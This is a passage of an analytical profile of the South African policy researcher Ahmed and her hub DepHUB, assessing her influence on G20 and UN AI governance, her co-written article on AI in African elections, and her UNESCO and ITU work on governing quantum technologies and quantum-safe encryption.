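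The G20 did not create a CCGAID. Its leaders did welcome the AI for Africa Initiative in their declaration of 22 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*). They adopted the declaration despite Donald Trump's absence and Argentina's opposition (allAfrica, 2025). The initiative relies on voluntary contributions of money and expertise, so its future is uncertain now that the G20's agenda has changed.

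### Did the proposals have any influence?

There is no good evidence that either proposal influenced these decisions. Similar recommendations were common in 2023, and some resemblances have an obvious common source. For instance, the Compact's definition of digital public goods is close to the hub's, but the UN had published a nearly identical one in its 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, and the hub organised its submission using the Roadmap's categories.

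Leila Minkara, in a profile from the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the scientific panel directly to a different source, a recommendation from the Secretary-General's high-level advisory body. Ahmed did take part in the Compact process a second time, by contributing a statement to the 2024 consultation for D4D Hub's advisory group. This is evidence that she had access, and perhaps that she was persistent, but not that she influenced the text.

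The chair of the G20 task force thanked nine knowledge partners by name, including Research ICT Africa but not DepHUB. The chair also thanked the T20 as a whole, but that does not show that anyone used the 2023 brief. No source connects the brief with the African Union's admission to the G20, which gave the union a place in the whole forum, not only in a committee on AI.

The hub may have another opportunity at the UN. The second dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments on priorities for international AI governance and take other stakeholders' contributions into account. The General Assembly will review the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, and may then decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

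## What has Ahmed produced with partners?

Ahmed's most substantial work with partners outside the G20 process is a 2025 UNESCO brief on quantum technologies. She also co-wrote a 2024 article on AI in African elections. She has belonged to many networks, but few have a public product with her name on it.

### Networks and memberships

Partnership on AI lists DepHUB under South Africa, and Ahmed joined its working group on demographic data and algorithmic fairness, according to her speaker biography for an OECD event. A bank, for example, must know which applicants are women to check whether its lending algorithm treats them worse, but collecting that information creates privacy risks. The biography doesn't include dates for her membership or any paper from it, so the 2024 interview remains her clearest product with the organisation.

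The same biography lists her as a member of the Policy Network on AI, a volunteer group within the Internet Governance Forum that discusses AI policy and drafts recommendations. It does not link her to a particular report or chapter.

Her role at the Digital for Development (D4D) Hub is better documented. She was the first chair of its Civil Society and Academia Advisory Group, which gives the European Union outside advice on digital cooperation with partner countries. She was appointed in late 2023, and her February 2024 statement to the UN consultation can be traced to the role. A LAS Art Foundation biography from 2025 or later still lists her as chair, but ITU referred to the role in the past tense in July 2026, so she probably stepped down in between.

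ICEGOV calls Ahmed a founding partner of the South African AI Association, an industry body that promotes responsible AI. That suggests she or the hub supported the association at its launch, but not that she ran it. Her biographies list no publications she wrote with the association.

AI for Circularity Exchange is Ahmed's own project, which she had founded by 2022. That year she described it to the World Science Forum as a platform for open debate. In sub-Saharan Africa, it promotes the use of AI in a circular economy, which keeps materials in use through repair, reuse and recycling. Her ITU biographies from 2025 and 2026 don't mention it. It may have lapsed, or she may have had more important things to list.

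Ahmed is also credited with contributing to *Towards Real Diversity and Gender Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. She "contributed significantly", according to her biography in ITU's *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* (2025), the programme entry for a session in Geneva. LAS Art Foundation says only that she contributed. Neither biography is independent confirmation, and "contributed" could mean anything from drafting a chapter to commenting on one. Some contribution is plausible, since she had already published on gender and AI at Research ICT Africa.

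The 2025 biography says Ahmed contributed to a sustainability report from the engineering association IEEE, while the 2026 one calls her a "key co-author" of it. Her credit for the African Union's framework has grown in the same way.

### AI in African elections

Ahmed wrote the elections article with Mehari Taddele Maru, a professor at the European University Institute (EUI), during her fellowship there. Ahmed and Maru (2024), in *Researchers*, argue that AI could help or harm African elections, depending on whether the public trusts it and whether the state can regulate its use by every party, including the one in power. Stuff, a technology site that republished the article, lists Ahmed's affiliation as the EUI and does not mention DepHUB.

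They describe four main uses: analysing data about voters, answering voters' questions through chatbots, checking voters' identities and detecting cyberattacks. Their examples of benefits include facial recognition in Ghana's 2020 election, which was meant to stop people from voting as someone else, and a fingerprint system that found duplicate registrations in Nigeria in 2019. They also say that Kenya's Umati project used language analysis to find hate speech on social media, and that AI-powered bots helped limit disinformation in South Africa's 2024 election.

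The harms are disinformation, surveillance and the suppression of political opponents. Ahmed and Maru cite the allegation that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used AI to target Kenyan voters with disinformation in 2017, which they say "potentially influenced the outcome". They also mention anonymous influencers in South Africa who spread polarising material, often with automated tools. They give Kenya's national identity scheme and Nigeria's telecoms companies as examples of poor data protection, and note accusations of surveillance.

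These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The paper's source for Ghana is a press release from the company that supplied the technology, and the paper doesn't estimate how many Kenyan votes the 2017 campaign changed. It also refers to a 2021 general election in Sierra Leone, but the country held general elections in 2018 and 2023.

Ahmed and Maru recommend clear rules against using AI to manipulate elections or suppress opposition, and guidelines that reflect African cultural values while protecting human rights. They also want transparency, public education to build trust, penalties for breaches and remedies for the people affected. Election bodies could start from the guidelines on digital and social media that the Association of African Electoral Authorities has adopted, and learn from Egypt's national AI council and a Kenyan government task force.

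Their most ambitious recommendation is that African states develop their own AI systems instead of just importing them. This is hard to reconcile with the obstacles they list, which start with a shortage of data scientists and limited infrastructure. Good purchasing rules would probably help most election bodies sooner. The authors recognise that a governing party that controls the regulator needs oversight, but they say little about who would enforce the rules against it.

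More recent evidence supports their general caution. In about mid-2025, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reported on a survey of election bodies in Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Balkans in *What does electoral AI look like in practice?*. These bodies already make limited use of AI for voter education in several languages, identity checks, social media monitoring and managing results. Kenya's electoral commission, for example, has developed WhatsApp chatbots for voter education. International IDEA treats older biometric systems as forerunners of AI, and some of Ahmed and Maru's examples also fit that description.

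At a workshop in Johannesburg, officials from English-speaking African countries told International IDEA that vendors often offered them products designed with little knowledge of local elections. The officials wanted to establish first whether a product met a real need, then check the vendor's election experience, the system's reliability and its compliance with data protection law. Many felt unprepared for outsiders who might use AI to disrupt a vote. International IDEA also recommends judging each use of AI by its risk, because a chatbot with flawed data can mislead voters in ways that are harder to predict than errors in signature matching. This advice is more practical than a general call for governance because an election body could apply it before any new law passes.

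### The UNESCO brief on quantum technologies

Quantum technologies control matter and light at the scale of atoms and subatomic particles. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states until they are measured, and this allows much faster methods for certain problems. Other quantum devices send information securely or take very precise measurements. Sensors were the most advanced of these technologies in 2025, and several were already on sale. Quantum computers had yet to show a practical advantage over conventional ones.

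Ahmed co-wrote UNESCO's *Human Rights Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* with Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of Sciences Po, a university in Paris. UNESCO's Information for All Programme issued it jointly with Sciences Po's technology policy centre and the EUI, and a Chinese publisher helped to fund the series. The brief gives Ahmed's affiliation as the EUI and does not list DepHUB as a partner. An automatic summary of a May 2024 ITU session on the draft includes the hub as a co-creator, but Ahmed herself named only UNESCO, Sciences Po and the EUI. The brief is therefore not a hub publication.

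UNESCO presented it at a European internet governance meeting on 12 May 2025, according to EuroDIG's *Exploring Frontier technologies for harnessing digital public good and advancing Digital Inclusion* (2025). Ahmed dated its publication to April 2025 at a session in Geneva that July. (The machine-made summary in Digital Watch's *Human Rights-Centered Global Governance of Quantum Technologies* (2025) has April 2024, which is a mistake.)

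**Encryption.** Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time, such as factoring very large numbers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of them quickly. Ahmed and de Leusse warn that this could expose nearly all data sent over the internet, including bank details, health records and journalists' communications. The warning is reasonable because, although some kinds of encryption are less vulnerable than others, most secure connections use a vulnerable kind to set up their keys.

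The danger begins before such a computer exists. Elodie Vialle, a journalist who trains others in digital safety, pointed out at the Geneva session that somebody could store encrypted messages today and read them years later. This matters most for information that stays sensitive for a long time, such as a source's identity.

There are two main defences. Post-quantum cryptography relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve, and it runs on ordinary equipment. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys as quantum states, so eavesdropping leaves detectable traces, but it needs special hardware. Ahmed and de Leusse say early in the brief that countries should cooperate on quantum-resistant encryption, but none of their recommendations is about switching to it. This is the brief's largest gap, because a poorer country could adopt post-quantum cryptography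 without owning a quantum computer.

By 2023, governments had announced $42 billion of public investment in quantum technologies. China accounted for $15 billion, or about 36% (rounded up to 40% in the brief). No African or Latin American country was in the top ten. Actual spending may differ from these announcements.

Ahmed and de Leusse argue that a small group of countries also dominates policy, infrastructure and training, and that existing digital inequality helps predict who will miss out. They report some activity outside that group. IBM partnered with the University of the Witwatersrand in 2019, intending to give 15 African research universities access to its quantum computers, and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences has its own training initiative.

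At the 2024 session, Ahmed presented this as a division between a "core", mostly the G7, that had gained enormously from past industrial revolutions, and a "periphery" that had not. China's leads in announced funding and AI patents don't fit this division well. They suggest that a country outside the core can catch up if its government spends enough, although few African governments could spend on that scale.

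**Gender.** The brief's most quoted figures are that 79% of quantum companies have no senior female leader and that only one in 54 applicants for quantum jobs is a woman. Both come from a 2023 survey by Quantum Futures, which Ahmed and de Leusse took from a report by the London School of Economics' Inclusion Initiative. They do not give the number of companies, the countries or the types of job. These details matter because one in 54, less than 2%, is so low. Ahmed and de Leusse also note how little research there is on the quantum workforce. The figures are good evidence of a serious imbalance but are not reliable as precise global estimates.

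Ahmed and de Leusse also suggest that quantum technologies could enable harassment and disinformation aimed at women. They do not explain what a quantum computer would add to the AI tools that people already use for this, so this is their least convincing warning.

### Lessons from AI and the recommendations

Ahmed and de Leusse's main lesson from AI is to start early, before companies and governments have settled the standards and built the infrastructure. They also want to build on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which already covers privacy and free expression, and to involve companies, researchers and civil society alongside governments. They expect AI rules to need updating where the two technologies combine.

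UNESCO's Xianhong Hu, who helped edit the brief, said in 2024 that there were about 600 sets of AI principles, that they were mostly consistent with each other, and that the difficulty was putting them into practice. If she is right, more agreement on principles for quantum technologies will not achieve much by itself.

The recommendations are a mixture of principles and practical steps:

- Governments should write adaptable rules in line with human rights law, and extend investment in electricity, computing and connectivity to the Global South.
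- Companies should share resources, form joint ventures and support start-ups from underrepresented groups.
- Universities should teach the human rights aspects of the technology, and offer scholarships and mentoring.
- Employers should audit their hiring, and the sector should collect data by gender.
- UNESCO should run knowledge hubs and help countries assess how ready they are.

The hiring audits and readiness assessments are specific enough to check later. Most of the rest has no cost estimate, deadline or order of priority, which is a weakness by the standard Ahmed set for international agreements in her 2024 interview. A 20-page brief for a UN programme could hardly settle budgets, but it could have included advice on which step a country with little money should take first.

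### Two questions in Geneva

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor from Aarhus, asked in July 2025 what "quantum governance" added to a growing list of concepts that already included internet, cyber, digital and AI governance. He asked whether it followed the definition of internet governance in the UN's 2005 Tunis Agenda, and how it related to the new UN dialogue on AI.

Ahmed replied that much of the investment in quantum technology was going into communications, sensing and a future quantum internet, which tied the technology to internet governance. De Leusse considered quantum technology a separate subject, but thought the Tunis principle that governments, business and technical experts should work together should still apply. Neither addressed the AI dialogue. Their answers justify discussing quantum technologies in existing forums, but don't show that these technologies need their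 own governance framework.

The other question was how to convince countries that have the technology to share it. Digital Watch attributes the question to Chris Buckridge, though the automatic transcript is garbled at that point and may have merged two speakers. Ahmed said this depended on cooperation and that UNESCO might be the platform for it. That answer does not give a leading country a reason to take part. Pieter Vermaas, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, favoured developing the technology in more places to see what would emerge.

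Vermaas had made a stronger argument in 2024. If quantum computers threaten encryption everywhere, he said, then the whole world needs protection, not only the countries that build the computers. *An Innovation Ecosystem Ethics Approach for Quantum Safe Transitions* (Ahmed, Bell and Sipinen, 2026) adds a reason based on self-interest, which is that one organisation's delay in switching to safer encryption can weaken the connected systems of others. A bank in Frankfurt has some reason to care about a Lagos bank's encryption if the two exchange payments.

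This argument applies to defences but not to the computers themselves. Neil Abroug, who spoke about France's quantum strategy at the 2024 session, said France had introduced export controls because a powerful machine could break encryption and help design military materials. He also said no country could solve the scientific problems alone. Leading countries will therefore probably share research and protective standards with partners they trust, and keep the most capable machines to themselves.

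### Work since late 2025

Ahmed has continued to work on quantum technologies, partly as a doctoral candidate at Delft. In an article for the Winter 2025 issue of *Computers & Society*, she argues that designing systems around their users is not enough when broken encryption could disrupt banking and government. She prefers "responsible research and innovation", which asks researchers and policymakers to anticipate effects, include the people affected, question their own assumptions and change course in response. She also warns that poorer countries face uneven risks because many rely on foreign providers, and that some may reasonably put broadband first. The article is short and conceptual, with no case study from an African country.

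The 2026 paper is closer to a policy tool. Ahmed, under her DepHUB affiliation, wrote it with Patrick Bell of the National Defense University and Maikki Sipinen, an independent expert. It was for an ITU conference that selected its research papers by double-blind review, according to ITU (2026). The three argue that changing the world's encryption is a problem of responsibility and power as well as engineering. Their framework combines four kinds of question (ethical, legal, societal and policy) with three layers (physical equipment, information, and decision-making) and five levels from the individual to the world, giving 60 combinations.

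For example, a health ministry considering the legal question in the information layer at national level could ask who is liable if a hospital keeps using old encryption and somebody later reads its records. The framework would help the ministry notice such a question, but not decide which of the 60 to deal with first. The conference slides contain no trial with a real organisation.

The subject is at least timely, as organisations had moved from planning to carrying out the switch to quantum-safe cybersecurity by May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *WEF report highlights supply chain risks in quantum-safe cybersecurity transition*. DepHUB, UNESCO and the ITU held a joint session on it in Geneva on 9 July 2026, which Ahmed moderated, and planned to use the discussion for another policy brief. The hub is a named partner in this work, unlike in the 2025 brief. The ITU also lists a 2026 working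 paper by Ahmed on responsible quantum innovation in the Netherlands.

She has been less visible in the AI debate at home. South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that somebody had used AI to draft it. Neither Ahmed nor the hub seems to have commented publicly on the draft or its withdrawal, though news coverage could easily have missed a comment. Van Rooyen (2026) writes in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new version should reach the cabinet by March 2027 and open for public comment only after that.
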